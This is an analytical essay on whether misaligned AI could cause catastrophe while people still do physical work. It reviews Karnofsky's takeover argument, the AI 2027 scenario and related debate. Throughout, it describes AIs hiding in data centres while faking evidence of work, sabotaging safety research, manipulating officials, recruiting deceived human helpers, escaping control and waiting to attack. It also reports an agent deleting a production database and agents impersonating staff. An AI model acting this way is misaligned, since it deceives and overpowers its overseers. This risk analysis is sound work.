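# Could misaligned AI cause a catastrophe while people still do the physical work?

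## The question, its terms and three grades of catastrophe

People who argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how much of the physical world an AI system would have to run first. In late 2026 an AI system can send messages, move money and write code, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. But the data centres that run the AI depend on power lines, and when a storm brings one down, a human crew has to repair it. Some people argue that an AI that cannot repair the grid it runs on can do only limited damage and has a good reason to keep the repair crews alive. Others reply that messages, money and code already affect much of the physical world, because people and machines act on them.

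The answer affects how much warning people would get. If a catastrophe requires robot-run mines, chip factories and power stations, governments could watch for their construction. If it requires only that companies and public bodies hand their computer work to AI, much of that handover may happen through ordinary office software. The answer may also depend on the kind of catastrophe.

### Terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A minor, familiar example is a system that cheats on a test to get a high score when the user wanted it to do the task. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety group Apollo Research, distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system does harm for some other reason. The paper also mentions a coding system that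 wiped a company's entire production database, the live data its service ran on, after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident alone does not show whether the cause was misalignment or a malfunction.

Digital-only delegation means handing AI the work that a person could do through a computer, while people and conventional machines do the physical work. For example, a shop owner might let an AI agent keep the books, answer customers and reorder stock, while people deliver the boxes and fill the shelves. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses "agent" to mean a system that takes on multi-step tasks and can use outside tools, inspect files, run commands and create or change documents by itself.

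How far such delegation goes depends on what Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. An affordance is an opportunity to affect the world, such as a connection to the shop's bank account. A permission is the authority to use an affordance, such as being allowed to pay small invoices without asking.

Physical control is direct AI command of robots, vehicles, factories, weapons or industrial equipment, with no person carrying out the step, as in a driverless taxi. A human intermediary is a person whom an AI gets to carry out a physical step. The AI may have hired, deceived, persuaded or coerced that person, or the person may simply be following procedure, like a warehouse worker who walks to whichever shelf a handheld scanner shows. An AI can often get the same result either way. For example, it could open a locked door by releasing an electronic lock through software, or it could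 phone a guard and persuade them to open it, though the guard could refuse.

### How much computer work AI agents do

Digital-only delegation has gone furthest inside the AI companies, which also publish the most detailed figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation in mid-August. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. But running time measures effort, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents were finishing 35% of tasks of that length with no help, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise does not by itself show that the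 agents improved. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

Adoption is more uneven elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues found that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people other than software developers. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40% of respondents from large organisations reported that they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey of workers and called adoption "widespread but shallow", because in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use generative AI at all.

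The quality of the work is uneven too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's work was at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own office tasks to the standard the group sets for an employee.

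### From a digital decision to a physical effect

Software without a body can reach the physical world through connected equipment, through people and through institutions.

Circuit breakers, pumps, valves, factory controllers and electronic locks often take commands over a network. An AI that gained access to the controls could use them at once, with nobody on site, but only for what the machines were designed to do. It could cut the power to a district by opening a remotely operated breaker, for example, but couldn't use the breaker to restring a cable. The forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, which imagines how AI might disempower humanity, takes its title from a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. People wrote Stuxnet without AI, but it shows that code can break heavy machinery through its controls.

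People can do almost any physical job, so an AI that can get them to act has a much wider reach. They may act on an instruction, such as a paid errand or an order that seems to come from the boss, or they may act on false information. According to the post, the Stuxnet worm also gave false information to the technicians at Natanz, who might otherwise have stepped in. In its account of how a misaligned AI could affect the physical world, an opinion piece in TIME begins with language, which the AI might use to influence people over social networks. Stix and colleagues describe a step that could come earlier, in which a highly advanced future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions. In that case, persuasion would also give the AI access to the connected equipment.

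Institutions routinely carry out decisions that software makes. A bank's fraud system freezes an account, and the customer cannot pay the rent. An electricity company's scheduling program ranks the week's repairs, and crews drive to the lines at the top of the list. Nobody in either case has to believe anything false, or even know that an AI is involved. So an AI that could not repair a power line might still decide which lines crews repair, if the company let it set the schedule.

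### Three grades of catastrophe

The mildest of the three grades is mass harm, meaning deaths or damage on a very large scale that humanity can recover from. Lasting loss of control means that people survive but can no longer decide their collective future or take that power back. Extinction means that no humans remain. "AI takeover" means any lasting loss of control that AI systems cause by acting to gain power, whether or not extinction follows.

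Public argument often blurs these grades. Researchers and executives quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios gives around 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A reader cannot tell whether the two agree without knowing which outcome each has in mind.

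Official definitions vary as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Stix and colleagues, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by a large international group of experts, requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The wiped database would meet the European definition but not the expert report's, because regaining control was simple. Lasting loss of control, as the term is used here, is a stricter standard than either. A rogue program that nobody could delete from the internet would meet the expert report's definition, but it would not count as lasting loss of control if humanity went on governing itself much as before.

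Stix and colleagues propose another scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The others end in disrupted infrastructure, engineered pandemics, war, a cyber incident, economic disruption or the manipulation of people. The scale runs from "deviation", with losses below roughly $1.4 billion, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and of maximum severity, with extinction as the example. The study leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain, but the present question requires a separate grade for it. Economic cost would be a poor measure of disempowerment, because factories could stay busy and shops full after people had permanently lost power.

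The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control. According to Computer Weekly, it also found too little evidence to determine when or how they might. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems, according to Axios. Axios does not list robot bodies, though access to real-world systems could include them.

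Some conditions for extinction may not apply to the other grades of catastrophe, and maintenance is the clearest example. AI systems run on chips that need power and cooling, and all of this equipment wears out. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argued there in January 2026 that before AIs killed the last person, they would have to be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Otherwise they would destroy themselves too. If people survive, an AI that held power over them could leave the upkeep of power lines to human crews. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while depending on humans for key physical tasks.

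That arrangement would instead require the crews to keep working for whoever gave the orders, and workers who could all stop at once might be able to take power back. Mass harm has neither requirement. An AI that set off a disaster would still have caused it even if the electricity failed a week later and the AI stopped running.

### Starting a catastrophe and outlasting one

People on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate the claim that AI could start a catastrophe without robots with the claim that it could outlast or finish one without them. To start a catastrophe, an AI needs enough reach to set off the harm. To outlast it, the AI needs something to keep the data centres running after the harm has disrupted the society that maintained them. Finishing is harder still, because the AI would have to kill everyone who survived the initial harm, or permanently hold the power it had seized.

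The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* sets out to answer sceptics who argue that an AI without a robot body has very limited options, so nothing confined to the internet could threaten extinction. In their view, such a system would probably not turn against people while it depended on them, for example for maintenance. This argument combines a claim about what an AI could start with a claim about what it would choose to start if it could not outlast the result. The second claim assumes that the AI values its own survival and judges its dependence correctly. An AI able to cause a disaster might hold back for this reason, but another might misjudge what it needed or have a goal that did not require it to survive.

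The same slip is possible in the opposite direction. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), compares disembodied AIs to a huge and fast-growing set of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to take down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison helps us picture how a catastrophe could start. But people on another planet would presumably have their own farms and power stations, and would live through the collapse of ours. AIs in data centres on Earth would need some other source of supply, which the comparison leaves out. They might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, so a takeover could begin with human labour and later do without it.

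### Four questions for every case

Four questions apply these distinctions to a particular case, real or imagined.

1. What physical steps does the harm need? A command to a connected machine may be enough, or somebody may have to make, carry, release or mend something.
2. Who or what performs those steps? The candidates are equipment under direct AI command, conventional machines and human intermediaries.
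3. Could those people refuse, or undo what they have done? Refusing takes knowledge of what is going on and a bearable price for saying no, and it achieves little if the AI can easily find someone else. Undoing takes time, spare parts and working communications.
4. Which grade of catastrophe follows: mass harm, lasting loss of control, extinction, or none of them?

Suppose a misaligned AI schedules repairs for an electricity company, and its goal is to keep one town without power after a storm. The storm has already damaged the line, so the AI only has to send the repair crews elsewhere. The crews are human intermediaries following procedure. They can refuse, and probably will once the town's hospital calls, and they can then repair the line in a day. This outcome isn't a catastrophe of any of the three grades. Now suppose the same AI schedules repairs for every electricity company on a continent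 and also supplies the fault reports that the crews and their managers read. The same people would do the same physical work, but they would take much longer to discover that they had a reason to refuse, and the delay could be long enough for mass harm.

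## Karnofsky's argument that AIs with only the internet could defeat humanity

The electricity example started with an AI that already had a job at every power company on a continent. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay in Cold Takes is the standard argument that AIs could defeat humanity even if they started with only computers and an internet connection. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, so his claim covers both extinction and lasting loss of control without separating them.

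Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He sets aside whether or why this would happen and argues only that the attempt could succeed. He thinks AIs about as capable as people would be dangerous enough if there were a great many of them, so his argument doesn't depend on the kind of superintelligence the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described, which could invent decisive weapons and out-plan everyone.

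### The seven steps

1. Each AI can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer could do. It has no body.
2. Whoever builds the first such AI can run several hundred million copies of it.
3. The copies share an aim and cooperate against people. They could communicate through something as ordinary as email.
4. The copies earn money, for example by trading or by inventing things, and spend it on more computing power, which runs more copies.
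5. They recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once AIs are in charge.
6. They obtain property where nobody can switch them off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". A human ally might be the legal owner, so the authorities would see nothing odd.
7. From the headquarters they build up enough force to overpower everyone else.

The first four steps need no new kind of physical work, because people already build and run data centres. In the fifth and sixth steps, human allies do whatever must be done in person, such as viewing a building or installing servers. There is already evidence on this part of the argument. AI systems hire or manage people at RentAHuman and Andon Market, and experiments have tested how well AI persuades people to act.

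The first step describes a future system, since the models Hong tested fell short of the standard for an employee. If AI reached that standard, the sums of money involved would be very large. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in a scenario the author considers more likely.

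But most of that money would go to the companies that owned the AIs, so the AIs would have to divert some of it or earn their own to pay for a headquarters. Karnofsky points out that a customer can usually rent server time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the payment.

### How the copy estimate works

Karnofsky calculates the figure of several hundred million copies briefly in the footnotes. He took the inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecast how much computing power it would take to create an AI able to transform the economy. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication.

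Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second shows how long the training hardware could run a single copy if it did the same amount of arithmetic again:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

By the same arithmetic, 300 million copies could instead run for one year each. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion (65% of 7.9 billion), so the copies would equal roughly 5% to 10% of it. He calls this "just a starting point", since the copies could earn money to run more copies.

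The number of copies depends only on the ratio of the computing power used for training to the computing power needed to run each copy. If each copy took ten times as much to run, there would be a tenth as many. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times what she expected a developer to have available in 2036, the rough date he chose for the first such AI. He says her central estimates would give even more copies, but at a later date.

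### What has changed since 2022

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's central forecast of transformative AI in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and most current discussion places it between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Training today's models also takes much less computing power than Karnofsky assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 10³⁰, although a reply to the post suggests that the company's largest models may have used more. With 10²⁶ FLOP, his formula gives only about 30,000 copies.

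But running a model also takes less compute than he assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, a token being a word or part of a word. It equates human thinking with about eight tokens a second. At that pace, a copy would need roughly 1 trillion to 5 trillion FLOP per second, while Karnofsky assumed 100 trillion. Combining the two companies' figures gives between 600,000 and 4 million copies for a year. This estimate is rough, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also spoken of "millions".

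A copy that thinks at human speed may still do less work than a human in the same time. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, while an hour of human thought comes to about 30,000. Allowing for this, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the AI could do at all. The number falls further if future models think for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the example of a model that needs 100 times as much computing power to run, so its developer could use it on only 1% as many tasks.

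The world's stock of chips is growing fast. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running nonstop, those agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. On a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

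These totals are in Karnofsky's range, but they cover the whole world's new chips, while he estimated what a single developer could run. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. So a single company that built Karnofsky's remote worker today would probably start with millions of copies. Running hundreds of millions would require much more hardware, or models that need much less computing power.

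A smaller number of AIs would weaken the part of the argument that relies on AIs outnumbering and out-producing people. Millions of AIs could still run a large fraud or break into a great many computers, but they could not match the output of 5 billion workers unless each was far more productive than a person.

Karnofsky also describes a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Most of the world's computing power would then be available for an AI to rent or steal, which he calls, in Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could copy itself onto a few servers, find some human allies and grow from there. This scenario doesn't require many AIs at the start, but the AI would have to grow for a long time without anyone stopping it.

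### People on another planet

Karnofsky uses his comparison with hostile people on another planet as a quick answer to the question of how AIs could be dangerous without bodies. He argues that if we would worry about those people, we should worry about the AIs.

The comparison works well for the fourth and fifth steps. People on Earth already earn salaries, trade shares, run companies and commit fraud without meeting the people they deal with. A hundred million experts who did nothing else could acquire a lot of money and many employees, and their distance from Earth would hardly matter.

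The comparison to people on another planet works less well for the sixth step. We could not switch those people off, and they would not need a headquarters here to stay alive. AIs run on machines in our buildings, so Karnofsky has to add the headquarters to his story. The comparison leaves out this dependence, which is the AIs' greatest weakness.

In another respect, the analogy understates the danger. Governments would presumably cut the connection to a hostile planet as soon as they understood the threat, and would lose little by doing so. But by the time AIs were numerous enough to be a threat, companies and governments might rely on them for much of their daily work, including looking for hostile AIs.

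For the seventh step, the people on the other planet would be in the same position as the AIs. They could hire an army or have one built, but the soldiers or robots would have to be on Earth.

### Where the argument needs robots

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines the AIs using their headquarters to move beyond digital activity by buying property, building factories and making robots, drones and other military equipment. They might also get people elsewhere to manufacture robots with a backdoor that would let the AIs take control of them later. Eventually the headquarters would have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

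So the first six steps don't require robots, but the seventh might, depending on the kind of force the AIs use. Karnofsky mentions three kinds. The AIs might break into computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable most other people's equipment, which requires no robots. They might develop extremely powerful new weapons, which people or machines would have to make. Or they might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, which would require factories to make it and soldiers or robots to use it.

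Disabling the world's equipment could cause mass harm by itself. But the survivors could walk into a data centre and disconnect it, or start repairing the equipment, and the AIs would need some physical means of stopping them. Karnofsky expects companies and armed forces to put AI in control of vehicles, robots and weapons over time anyway. He says this isn't strictly necessary for the situation to be risky, but the attack he describes is much easier if AI already has that control.

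Whether people would refuse to help depends on how much they know. A landlord who rents a warehouse to what seems to be a trading firm has no reason to refuse, and neither does the electrician who wires it. Workers who assemble weapons there might ask more questions. The police could undo this work by seizing the site before the AIs can defend it, but after that governments would have to fight for it.

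With enough human allies, AIs might take lasting control from humanity without any robots, by ruling through an army and a police force that obeyed them. Extinction would require the allies to die too, so the AIs would need machines to finish the killing and take over the allies' work. Karnofsky includes robots in the story but doesn't work out how many the AIs would need or how long it would take to build them.

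### Switching off the servers

Karnofsky agrees that people could make things harder for the AIs by shutting down or attacking the few places where most servers are. He thinks the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe, like rebels who avoid a hopeless early attack. They might set up several headquarters, possibly underground, or stay in a company's own data centre and fake the evidence that they were working on its projects.

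Newer figures make the secret headquarters less plausible, at least for a large population of AIs. By the memory supply estimates that Epoch AI summarises, running 33 million to 171 million agents on the best models would take all the AI memory shipped through 2027, and nobody could hide more than a small fraction of that in a rented building. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so two governments could reach most of it.

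Falling costs would help the AIs, though. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued for two more years, a population of AIs with today's abilities would cost less than a hundredth as much to run, and a much smaller site might be enough.

AIs hiding inside a company's data centre would avoid the problem of size, because the hardware is already there and everyone expects it to be busy. But the company could still turn it off, so the AIs would be safe only while nobody suspected them or while the company was unwilling to lose their work. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this trade-off: a hidden headquarters can hold relatively few AIs, while large numbers of them would have to run on hardware that people can turn off.

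### Rival AIs and warning signs

Many companies and governments will have AI, so rival AIs might keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs prefer to cooperate against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. The reply is correct, but it relies on the third step, which he assumed at the start.

Some readers of the essay have challenged that assumption. AIs that work for different owners might have different goals, and they would need a way to trust one another before revolting. Anything that helped them build that trust could also help their overseers. If AIs plotted by email, for example, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope, but that AIs built by very similar methods may resemble one another more than they resemble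 people. He also said he would be extremely nervous if safety depended on hostile AIs failing to cooperate. His reply gives a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the AIs would cooperate.

Karnofsky expects warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. One reader replied that a civil war divides people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and would have a reason to unite against it. The reader conceded that humanity has a mixed record of uniting against global problems.

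Small warning signs have already appeared. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Karnofsky predicted scattered incidents of roughly this kind, and that they would not lead the world to stop using AI. Such incidents don't show that AIs are cooperating or preparing a larger attack.

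### Competition between states

Another critique, also from 2022, accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts that it would begin in the peaceful commercial world of Karnofsky's story. It predicts that the United States and China would compete fiercely for chips, research and raw materials in the years before 2036, because each would see the other's lead in AI as a threat to its existence. The first country to build a human-level AI might have only six months to two years before another country had one too. It would be under pressure to turn that lead into a concrete advantage, so it might put the AIs to work on drones, mines and surveillance before slower scientific research.

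Another doubt raised in the critique is whether anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers so quickly. Somebody would have to divide up the work, and a new medicine or machine would still need physical trials and a regulator's approval. Phil Trammell similarly argues, in a report that Epoch AI summarises, that even with millions of virtual researchers, the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining their work could limit progress. These obstacles would slow the AIs' plans as well as their employers', although AIs might manage other AIs better than people could.

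According to the critique, governments will probably pay for the first human-level AI, partly because of the price. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. This reason is now weaker, because at the same price per FLOP, the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic reports would cost about $1 billion, which a company can pay by itself. The military reasons for governments to get involved don't depend on the price.

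Rivalry between states could make the sixth step easier. To protect their research from spies and missiles, governments might build fortified sites with their own power supply and a small, isolated staff. Such a site would have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters needs, and the AIs would not have to trick anyone into providing it. If the same governments also let the AIs operate drones and other weapons, the AIs would have physical control from the start, and the takeover would no longer depend on what they can do with only the internet.

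## AI 2027, a scenario in which the AI waits for robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a more detailed takeover story than Karnofsky's, with dates and robot production figures. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In the "race" ending, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered the more plausible of the story's two endings, OpenBrain ignores signs that its AI is misaligned because a Chinese rival is close behind.

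| Date in the story | What happens | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| March to September 2027 | AIs take over most of OpenBrain's research | The people who already run its data centres |
| December 2027 | An AI advises politicians, officials and generals | Nobody new |
| 2028 | The United States and China open special economic zones for factories and laboratories | Human workers, with an AI directing them |
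| End of 2028 | Factories make a million robots a month | Robots and human workers |
| 2029 | Both countries arm, then make peace, and zones open around the world | Mostly robots and drones |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | Machines under its command |

### Losing control through advice

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. The copies run in data centres that people built and maintain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Slow factory construction would not hold back Agent-4's research, because that research is software work.

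Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to protect Agent-4 and increase its power. In December 2027, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress begin consulting Agent-5, most of them for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues call that December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

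Up to this point, people have done no physical work for Agent-5 beyond the normal upkeep of its servers. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, trades favours and supplies evidence for something that officials already want to believe. AI 2027 says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the plot does not depend on persuasive powers beyond those that experiments have measured.

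Those officials could still refuse. An open coup would be risky for Agent-5 at this point because, according to *AI 2027*, people could probably "pull the plug". The officials don't do so because the case against Agent-5 is circumstantial and they are afraid of losing to China. So in early 2028 people have lost control mainly in the sense that nobody powerful wants to take it back. The loss becomes lasting only if Agent-5 can keep people content or ignorant until they are too weak to resist. *AI 2027* predicts that it will, but if clear proof of Agent-5's plans emerged in spring 2028, governments would still have armies and could still cut the power.

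### People build the first robots

In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and most regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 tells them how to build each factory, step by step, through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Lifland explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that people build the first robots, which then build factories that make more robots.

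The workers are human intermediaries who know what they are building but not how the AI plans to use it. They could walk out, and that would matter at first, because the new robot economy still depends on shipments from the ordinary economy. But they have good wages and a patriotic reason to stay.

By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with everyone else. It compares this buildup to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and expects superintelligent managers to convert factories faster.

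Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* suggests that this is very ambitious. It estimates that a surge in demand like the one during that war would double production of four-legged robots every five to eight months, and of more mature designs every 10 to 16 months. Even at the faster of these rates, production would grow only about three- to fivefold in a year. To reach a million a month in December 2028, factories would already need to be making roughly 190,000 to 350,000 a month in January 2028. A new factory also takes at least six months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, so the scenario depends heavily on converting existing factories.

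One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the story relies too much on humanoid robots when "billions of human-shaped things" can already follow instructions. This is a good point about 2028, when human workers with smartphones are doing what the AI wants. If robot production fell years behind schedule, Agent-5 could hold on to its political power and keep using people, but it could not kill them without losing its workforce.

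### Why the AI waits

By 2029 both countries have large arsenals of drones and missiles. Their AIs negotiate a peace treaty and propose replacing themselves with a single new AI, Consensus-1. Governments think it will serve humanity, but it serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. By then everyone knows that the machines would win a fight, so people could not take power back even if they wanted to. Consensus-1 still waits until mid-2030, when it decides that people are in the way of its expansion. It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

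That is about two and a half years after people lost their last chance, according to AI 2027. The AI waits mainly because it values reliability over speed. In late 2027 humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and a failed attack could set the AI back permanently. It loses very little by waiting, because its plans extend to all of space and can start a few years later.

The AI also waits because it would need to handle maintenance without people. Lifland told AXRP that it wants to be extremely sure it has "a self-sufficient base" before it acts, which is Cotra's condition for surviving without people. In the meantime, it sees almost no risk that humans will turn against it. Lifland admitted that it may be slightly odd for the AI to be so sure of its hold over people while doubting its own factories, and said that the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

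The same caution explains why Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain. Karnofsky's AIs set up a secret headquarters, but Lifland doubts this would work well. Leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have far less computing power than its rivals, and someone might notice it. An AI that stays gets more and more responsibility from the company, and then from the government too. Lifland thinks escape makes more sense for an AI that cannot pass its goals on to its successor, because the company will replace it anyway.

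### A scenario in which the AI acts sooner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an AI that acts sooner in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, gets copies of itself out of the company that made it. It acquires money and computing power online and finds people to do physical jobs for it. Then it causes a worldwide epidemic while people still run most of the economy. The survivors need AI to develop treatments and robots to replace lost workers, so they give Sable more computing power and machinery. Humanity dies out later, after Sable develops technology that no longer depends on people.

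So neither AI wipes out humanity while it still needs human labour. The two scenarios differ most in when mass harm occurs. In *AI 2027* it comes only with the extinction, and living standards rise until then. Sable causes mass harm early, using human helpers, and the disaster makes people more dependent on Sable.

They also make different assumptions about those helpers. Agent-5 needs a great many, but they work openly, in legal jobs, for employers and governments that approve of the project, so none has to keep a secret. Sable needs fewer people at first, but it has to find them online and either keep them from working out what they are part of or find some who don't mind. A suspicious bank or laboratory could obstruct Sable, whereas a bank would have no reason to stop a payment to a government-backed factory.

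After the epidemic, Sable's helpers cooperate because they want to live. Lifland mentions a similar story by another writer, in which an AI releases a biological weapon and then gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. He thinks such plans are possible but harder than working from inside a trusted company. An AI that attacks early also has to rely on people who have just seen what it can do, unless it can hide its role.

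### Could better defences stop the attack?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of the story for the sake of argument but challenges the ending. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, although medicine in the same story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He thinks the AI's success in biology, hacking or persuasion is "far from a slam-dunk".

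His argument about biology includes some arithmetic. Epidemiologists use R0 for the number of people that one infected person infects in a population with no immunity. Buterin supposes that cleaner indoor air cuts transmission by a factor of four, that instant testing cuts it by three because people isolate sooner, and that a general boost to the immune system cuts it by 1.5. Together that makes:

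4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease that would otherwise spread from each patient to 15 others would then spread to fewer than one, and the outbreak would shrink. Sensors that detect unknown viruses would also make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed. Buterin argues that if such an attack were likely to fail even partly, an AI that was already powerful would have a strong reason not to try it, though he doesn't claim that people would come through an attack unharmed.

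He expects defenders against hacking to win in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in critical software before releasing it. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI that is loyal to them and checks what other AIs tell them. Politicians and officials could get this protection first, since their decisions matter most.

Buterin sets three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that the hostile AI does not control must run physical security. The AI must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And people must still want to defend themselves, which they may not if the AI controls what they read and hear. In the race ending, the AI has captured the government and the media and is deeply involved in the military, so at least two of these conditions have failed well before 2030.

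The replies focus on who would build the defences. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, pointed out that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Another commenter, abramdemski, added that all the best AIs are on the same side, so they could fail to build any defence that would stop them, or build it badly. Kokotajlo thinks they could avoid suspicion by spending lavishly on other safety projects.

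Tom Davidson, another participant, was less sure. He suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and compare the list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo answered that a few employees might draw the right conclusion but would not convince enough of their colleagues.

How well an AI could hide its sabotage probably depends on the defence. People can test an air filter with simple instruments and install it themselves, so a bad one would be hard to disguise. An advanced immune treatment that only an AI understood would be much harder to check.

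Kokotajlo conceded that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare countermeasures in time, that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that the real events would probably look more like "a messy war" than a single clean strike. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, though at least one of them would need an aligned AI. Davidson thought even an aligned AI six months behind might be enough, since the hostile AI needs years to build its factories. A trustworthy rival would therefore make the reply to Buterin much weaker than it is if one group of misaligned AIs is far ahead, in which case the reply is strong.

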